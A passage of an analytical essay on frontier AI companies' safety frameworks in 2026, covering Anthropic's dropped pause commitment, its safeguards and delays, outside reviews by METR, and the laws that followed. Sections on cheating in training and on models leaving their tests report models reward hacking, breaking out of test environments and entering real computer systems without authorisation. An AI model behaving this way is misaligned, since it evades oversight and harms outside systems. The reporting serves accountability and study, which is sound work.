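This is the best evidence for the critics' view that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was about to constrain the company, but it isn't conclusive. Anthropic had redefined the threshold twice by then, and the old one concerned what a particular model could do. The company might also have argued that its safeguards were good enough or used its escape clause. Still, its leaders had anticipated this, and Karnofsky wanted to make the change well before the last moment because he thought it might be close.

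The announcement also supports Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest about danger once honesty no longer forced it to stop. The company did then declare that it had reached its most serious threshold, but its duty to tell investors about important risks may have influenced that decision just as much.

Karnofsky also admitted that he did not believe any frontier AI company would pause or significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like this. He said this had never been a main aim. Like other defenders, he had hoped for earlier safeguards, better laws and wider agreement about the risks.

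The removal undermined the defence of RSPs in the title of Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right*, though it left several others intact. Hubinger now told readers to put less weight on his original argument, because it had depended on the policies becoming law and he thought this extremely unlikely. Another participant in the discussion, who had disagreed with Habryka about RSPs, conceded that Habryka's view had held up better.

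Habryka also thought the policies had diverted much of the AI safety community's talent and funding. He estimated that roughly 60% had gone into testing models and designing conditional commitments, when he had wanted the community to campaign for limits on the computing power used in training. Others in the discussion thought his estimate was too high. Karnofsky replied that he had seen almost no political support for an immediate slowdown either, so the same disappointments were an even stronger argument against campaigning for one.

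### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, started out fairly negative about version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model while the commitment stood would have caused a scandal, and a pause would have been a credible warning. If Anthropic admits to a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead anyway, it will not get the same reaction.

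They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought a pause was likely. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and eventually use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, since it is better to be honest than to leave a commitment in place that the company wouldn't follow. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it had decided to proceed.

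This reasoning assumes that Anthropic was never going to pause. If that is true, the new policy is more honest than the old one, which was safety-washing to the extent that people believed it. If there was some chance that the company would have kept its promise, the public lost something that better reports don't replace.

GovAI also thought that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models. The new documents also rely mostly on the company's account of itself. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and left out important information.

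GovAI's strongest criticism started from Anthropic's own argument that no company can safely slow down alone. If so, the remedy is a rule that applies to all companies, and a company that believes this should campaign hard for one. GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less than its argument implied it should. One critic of Karnofsky's post objected more angrily to its treatment of political will as something companies don't influence. The critic argued that Amodei had spent years telling people a pause was unrealistic, and that he stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public.

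Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June. The company also described what a coordinated pause would need, including agreement among several leading developers and rules for starting and ending it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

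By 30 November, Amodei was proposing a law that could block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless the models' safety had improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The law would bind all companies to a rule close to the one Anthropic had withdrawn for itself in February. He preferred it to limits on computing power because it would give companies a reason to build safer technology, which had been one of the original arguments for RSPs.

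### Would other companies follow?

GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Many of these companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Karnofsky hoped they would copy the new version too, and that outsiders would then compare the quality of the companies' reports.

It is unclear how far either has happened. OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, but it is not necessarily weaker. It would also be hard to blame Anthropic for every later retreat, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made allowances in 2025 for their rivals' behaviour.

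### A delay without a commitment

Anthropic then delayed training its next model, although its policy no longer promised such a delay. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, back by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage appears in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights before training the next generation, and that no incident had caused the delay.

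He also disclosed two other delays, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

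Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. So a leading company can slow down by itself, at least briefly, and think it worthwhile. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to mind, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

The delay is consistent with Karnofsky's position, since he objected to promising a pause in advance, not to pausing. But it doesn't restore the advance commitment that critics wanted to keep, because Amodei presented it as a fresh decision and Anthropic will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to resume. Anthony Aguirre had raised the same problem with company-run pauses in 2023.

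On automated research, too, Anthropic asks more of the industry than it does alone. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with much of what Amodei wanted from lawmakers, but considered the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "still woefully inadequate". The company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

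## Did the policies change what companies do?

A company that publishes strict limits and carries on as before is safety-washing. But a company can also be careful for reasons unrelated to its policy, such as fear of a scandal. The policies therefore deserve credit only where a written limit led a company to do something burdensome that it would otherwise have skipped or put off.

The clearest example of a policy changing what a company did is from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the model was safely below the policy's weapons threshold. Before it had the model, Anthropic had written the rule that required these stricter safeguards.

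### How the ASL-3 rule worked inside Anthropic

The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers that detect and block help with these weapons in conversations. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something very much like an RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

Karnofsky gives a lot of the credit to the way the policy got departments to cooperate. Engineers have to build a classifier into the live products. Someone then has to keep it fast and cheap, update it whenever the products change, deal with customers it has wrongly blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions. Other companies that sell access to Claude have to run it too. These jobs fell to busy people with different managers and different ideas about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a goal that everyone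 knew the leadership supported, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise some teams would have made the work a priority and others wouldn't, leaving the protection weak.

Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later proposed changing the safeguards, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This pressure was mild, but it did not depend on any threat to pause.

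Karnofsky thinks the policy has had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data can leave its systems. Because the files that contain a model's weights are enormous, these limits would make a thief take longer to copy them and give staff more chance to notice. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights took effort away from many small, dull improvements that protect against all kinds of attack.

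Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required preventing even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes the company probably met that weaker requirement even without the limits on outgoing data.

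This makes Anthropic's May 2025 amendment, which removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers, look more like an adjustment to what the company could manage. But if Karnofsky is right about the lower bar, Anthropic also did more than it had to, and a company interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do that.

Karnofsky has worked on Anthropic's policy full-time since January 2025, so he has a strong incentive to think it worked. But he volunteers that he is unsure the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it got. His account also has some outside support. Bengio and colleagues reported that other companies added safeguards in 2025 when their tests raised the same worry. The companies may have acted because their frameworks required it, but any large company with such worrying test results might have done the same without one.

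### Eleven months without the classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large gap in these protections. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models to give feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could spot the problem from the records.

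Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months.

| Source of the conversations flagged as high risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to find weaknesses | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did no harm. But for most of a year, Anthropic had unknowingly fallen short of METR's 2023 standard, which also covered insiders. It had overlooked the platforms in its February Risk Report and rated the risk as very low, which it has since corrected to low. It also concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

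The policy therefore led Anthropic to build a serious safeguard, but did not ensure that it was switched on everywhere. To its credit, Anthropic published the details, and The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

### Earlier promises and the latest safety index

Companies had made voluntary promises before the first RSP. In July 2023, seven of them agreed to eight commitments with the White House, including on outside testing and security, and nine more joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

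The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study relied on public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have had security measures it didn't disclose. But outsiders can't tell whether it did, and the study criticised the White House for creating no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. It also found many commitments so vaguely worded that it was unclear what would satisfy them.

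This is only indirect evidence about RSPs. The six highest scorers all have safety frameworks, but they are also among the largest and most closely watched AI companies, so they might have scored well anyway.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has a similar limitation. It graded companies partly on their safety frameworks, so a high score is not independent evidence that a framework changed anything. Krishan (2026) reported in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike That Killed* that seven experts graded nine companies and Anthropic led in five of the six areas. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". The industry as a whole failed on existential threats, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026).

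### What made companies slow down in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI delayed or stopped work several times in 2026. None of the cases below seems to have happened because a model crossed a capability threshold in the company's own policy.

| Action | What prompted it | Before or after a public incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos-class models from general release, February to June | Their hacking ability | Before |
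| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month, April | Models cheating on training tasks, and errors in the training system | Before |
| OpenAI limits its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, until 9 July | A request from the US government | Before |
| Anthropic pauses cyber tests and some training, August | Models entering real outside systems | After |
| OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gaining limited internet access | After |
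| Anthropic postpones its next pretraining run, November | The leadership's wish for better alignment and security first | Its chief executive said no incident caused it |

The Mythos delay was probably the biggest sacrifice. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Replying in October to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei said he thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By then, Anthropic judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the four-month delay was a large part of the lead.

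But Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd to leave them out of the main threats. The company's most costly restraint of the year therefore concerned a danger for which its policy set no limit. The restraint is good evidence that Anthropic can be cautious, but it does little to show that the policy causes that caution.

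The delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei listed as good for safety and costly to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the others:

- support for SB 53, California's AI safety law
- very strict biological safeguards
- Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- a clash with the US Department of War
- support for export controls
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
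- detailed reports on its models and their risks
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Only the biological safeguards and the reports clearly follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most of the rest is politics or business strategy. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot by making these decisions, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced it to make several of them.

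Calvin also listed nine actions by Anthropic, including its heavy spending on automating AI research, the removal of its pause commitment, and a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility and called the spending ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better. One was a letter telling Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test. The company later retreated from that letter.

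In June, the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the intervention to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Officials were evidently not satisfied with Anthropic's own judgement that its safeguards were ready.

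### Cheating in training

Anthropic's April freeze may have done as much for safety as the Mythos delay, which got more attention. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

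To find out what might have happened otherwise, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly.

Around the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it could return to its old work. This conditional pause was much like those METR had proposed, except that it applied to products and Anthropic set the conditions when it needed them, not years in advance. Anthropic cited the growing strength of its models and its heavy use of autonomous agents, and did not mention a threshold.

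### The models that left their tests

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment. This prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator's test environment had been open to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it wasn't. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing, in which it had intentionally given Mythos 5 internet access.

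Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of its own by 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

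Anthropic blamed poor operational security and faults in the models, which had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, because a capability test is of little use if the model refuses to try. Safety frameworks depend on tests of dangerous capabilities, and here the testing itself had become dangerous. A capability threshold does little to address that, since a developer has to run the test to find out whether the model has crossed it.

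After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed.

OpenAI went further. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). A longer halt in September covered both training and evaluation of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model also has to pass one review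 before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

These halts show that a leading company can stop, but they were emergency responses. An RSP was supposed to make a company stop before something went wrong, at a point it had chosen in advance. Years of work on safety frameworks may have given both companies the staff and habits to react quickly. But Anthropic's existing monitoring had not caught the company's own incidents, and Anthropic looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure.

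In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he now expects a leading company to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to act if a model stays below the threshold but seems dangerous in the way the rules were meant to catch. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release, but he still wants them to honour thresholds that seem too strict, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons to make an exception.

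In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In August, the company reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, which was the old test, but did not meet the new one. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the new wording, but the change may also have meant it did not have to extend its ASL-3 protections.

### How reliable are the Risk Reports?

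Anthropic's Risk Reports include much that a company worried only about its image would leave out. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it didn't have to. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior staff had argued both for and against the change.

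Anthropic's reasoning is weaker than its disclosure. Part of its case is that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had failed to notice its models breaking into real websites. He also found that the company sometimes conceded an objection without changing its conclusion.

Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages and code. The review took 24 minutes and was largely favourable, but it criticised one passage as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not rewrite the section. A model's assessment of claims about itself is weak evidence, but this one pointed readers to a passage and a redaction they could ask about.

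The company also grades its own progress on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it reported meeting its goal for testing the weapons classifiers early. Karnofsky expects missed goals to lead to embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. Anthropic can change the goals, but it has said it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it.

Some people who left the companies in autumn 2026 thought such efforts were far from enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). Evan Hubinger, now Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied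 that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, October 2026).

### How far has outside review gone?

METR has done most of the outside reviewing. It advised Anthropic on its first policy, so it is not a complete outsider, but it has been willing to criticise the company. It began with a pilot review (METR, 2025) of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In early 2026, it ran a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents the companies use internally, which it published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

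In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of automated research causing a catastrophe was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found the sample too small and the questions too crude to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

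METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. This matters because a company can be right about a risk even if its process would not have caught a mistake. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

The terms of these reviews have varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. By the time the review came out on 20 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would get much more access, similar to an employee's, and would publish its results.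 Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic chose to do all of this, and when the August report came out, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet used its power to request an outside review.

METR's deeper access soon revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress was the main test in its automated research threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

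The difference between "not yet 2" and "about 2" mattered because, under version 3.0, an outside review could become compulsory only if a model passed this threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. A companion study estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the study as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

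Outsiders can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could state its conclusions freely and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but the public has to trust its judgement. That is still better than having only the company's judgement. That same week, before it amended its share filing, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

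## Did the policies serve as pilots for binding law?

Anthropic let METR examine its records, though no law required it to. Defenders of RSPs expected the public to rely on this kind of goodwill only for a short time. They thought companies would test safety rules on themselves, and governments would then make the rules that worked compulsory for everyone.

### The testbed argument

METR called voluntary RSPs a "testbed" for later regulation. It wanted rules requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and to restrict a model when nothing else would contain the risk. Someone first had to settle many details, such as which tests to run, how often to run them, and which protections each ability calls for, and companies could experiment with these quickly. METR expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would compare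 and criticise the policies while the companies' staff solved the practical problems of following them. Regulators could then start from practices that worked and hire the people who had run them. METR didn't think laws should simply copy the policies, and expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had set.

Christiano expected RSPs to make regulation easier, and would otherwise have had significant reservations about them. He thought a published policy would show lawmakers what companies can already do, give critics something specific to attack, and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He also thought a competent government would already be regulating. He acknowledged that he was no policy expert and that he had mostly recommended RSPs where the likely alternative was less action. One commenter feared that companies would instead lobby governments to enforce the companies'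 own framework, which would create a perception of safety and distract from stronger measures.

Hubinger described how the policies could lead to law in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Companies would promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities, and governments would then make those promises binding on every developer, ideally with stricter terms. By the time a model might be capable of taking over, researchers would understand its inner workings well enough to judge whether it was safe. The law would then require that check before any further scaling.

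He had political reasons for starting with companies. He wrote that governments are very good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies have accepted a safety standard and the other 20% are moving ahead without it, because the solution is obvious. He also believed that political influence grows with use. US presidents who get one bill through Congress tend to find the next one easier, so a modest early win on AI could lead to bigger ones. He thought companies would also accept strict limits more readily if the limits applied only to models they had not built yet.

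Karnofsky hoped that, if enough people wanted strong rules, the law would require at least what companies were already doing. Otherwise, he thought the voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get.

Campos knew of no industry that had tightened its framework much within a few years, and feared that lawmakers would adopt a weak version and leave it in place. Hubinger answered that new policy windows, periods when politicians are ready to act, would keep opening.

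### The Seoul commitments

Companies first made a joint promise to governments about their frameworks on 21 May 2024, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish the thresholds.

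Governments also took on some of the work. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including on when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. If the nations had done so in time, legislators could have written common limits into law, but none of the three laws that followed contains any. The figures for computing power or revenue in these laws only determine which models and companies are covered.

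### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of AI uses. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how makers of the most capable models can comply with the Act.

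| | Seoul commitments | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one | Publish one | Publish one | Give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary |
| Duty to follow it | A promise only | Yes | Yes | Yes, for companies that sign the code |
| Who sets the thresholds | The company | The company | The company | The company, under rules about their form |
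| Duty to halt | A promise not to develop or deploy above the thresholds | None | None | Signatories may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable |
| Outside checks | Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Describe the company's approach to using them | A new state office oversees developers | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and the Commission can test models itself |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

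California's lawmakers came close to endorsing the testbed argument. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) state that the major developers had already made it "an industry best practice" to create, use and publish frameworks. But some were not reporting enough to protect the public, so the state would make reporting mandatory. This is nearly Hubinger's example of the 80% and the 20%. He was right that a legislature can easily justify acting when some developers lag behind a voluntary standard.

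The law applies in full to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

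A developer with less revenue must provide a simpler report at release and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a framework. A well-funded company that trains a very powerful model before it has much revenue could therefore avoid the law's main duty.

Companies had previously defined catastrophic risk for themselves. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold for severe harm far higher. But the law sets no probability threshold, so each developer still decides how likely such an incident can be before it must withhold a model.

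New York added a few things to California's model. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, was much stronger. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law does not include that ban.

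### The European version

The EU did not begin with company frameworks. Its member states gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that the companies made their commitments at Seoul. The Act already required makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it did not explain in detail how. The process set out in the EU's code of practice looks a lot like an RSP.

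A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security writes a framework and divides each systemic risk into tiers. It defines the tiers mainly by what a model can do, as in a capability threshold. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current capabilities so that the company plans ahead. The company must always consider the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce that risk and may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

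This is the nearest thing in force to a legally backed pause commitment, but the company still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and makes the first judgement of whether its model meets them. Unlike under a voluntary policy, a regulator can challenge the company's decisions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

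Companies don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused. Those that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. This makes the code less binding than it looks, but the Act and its fines still apply to Meta. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, or 3%. California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that needs a framework.

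### What lawmakers carried over

Lawmakers mostly copied the practice of publishing a framework and following it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills with international rules and finds four recurring measures, including a safety framework, its public disclosure and an assessment of the model's risks. It describes these as part of an emerging global baseline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York soon used it as a blueprint.

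RSPs were distinctive in 2023 because companies committed to stop under certain conditions, but neither state law requires developers to stop. Neither law contains a limit set by a regulator, either. At Seoul, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Sixteen months later, California's law required them only to describe their thresholds and their approach to safeguards. METR had expected outsiders to ask for more than companies had volunteered, but California required less on halting than companies had promised at Seoul.

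SB 53 also required little outside checking. After vetoing a stronger bill in 2024, Newsom convened experts, who recommended principles based on "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into practice. But *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes that narrowed the bill to meet objections. These changes removed independent audits, due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for what companies disclose. The title of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), describes it similarly.

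In 2026, Karnofsky similarly thought that a requirement to have a policy like an RSP was a substantial part of the most promising laws that had passed or nearly passed. But he did not think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

His reason should worry anyone who still hopes for a mandatory pause. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry down too much, and find it far easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. He had once hoped that if companies agreed an ambitious set of safeguards was desirable, governments would be more likely to require it. He now put more hope in companies adopting many useful practices that don't slow them down, which governments could then require one at a time.

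If he is right, the testbed works best for measures that require companies to give up little. A company can publish a framework without giving up any product, so it is easy to show that publishing one is feasible. Nobody can show that a long pause is feasible unless a company takes one. Companies had promised to pause, but legislators can't learn from a promise how much a pause would cost or whether rivals would use it to get ahead.

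Karnofsky recognised that removing Anthropic's pause commitment might lead lawmakers to conclude that companies' talk about safety meant little, since companies would not do alone what they recommended to everyone. It might instead convince lawmakers that they could not leave safety to companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true.

### Two documents at Anthropic

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own "frontier AI framework" but lets the developer choose which document that is. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties in California. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where the law does not require it.

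The pause commitment was in the voluntary document, so the law's duty to comply did not apply to it when Anthropic rewrote the policy two months later. Nathan Calvin objected to this use of a second, weaker framework. Other companies could also keep their ambitious promises in one document and their enforceable ones in another.

There is a decent reason to keep the voluntary policy separate from the legal document. If every new safety idea immediately became a legal obligation, companies would hesitate to announce any. A company can also change a voluntary policy quickly when it finds a mistake. The legal document isn't weaker in every respect. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold. California's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

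SB 53 can also apply to the voluntary policy, because it bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them. If a company described a pause commitment in its voluntary policy as firm while planning to ignore it, California's Attorney General might have a case. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

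### Does the law repair vague promises?

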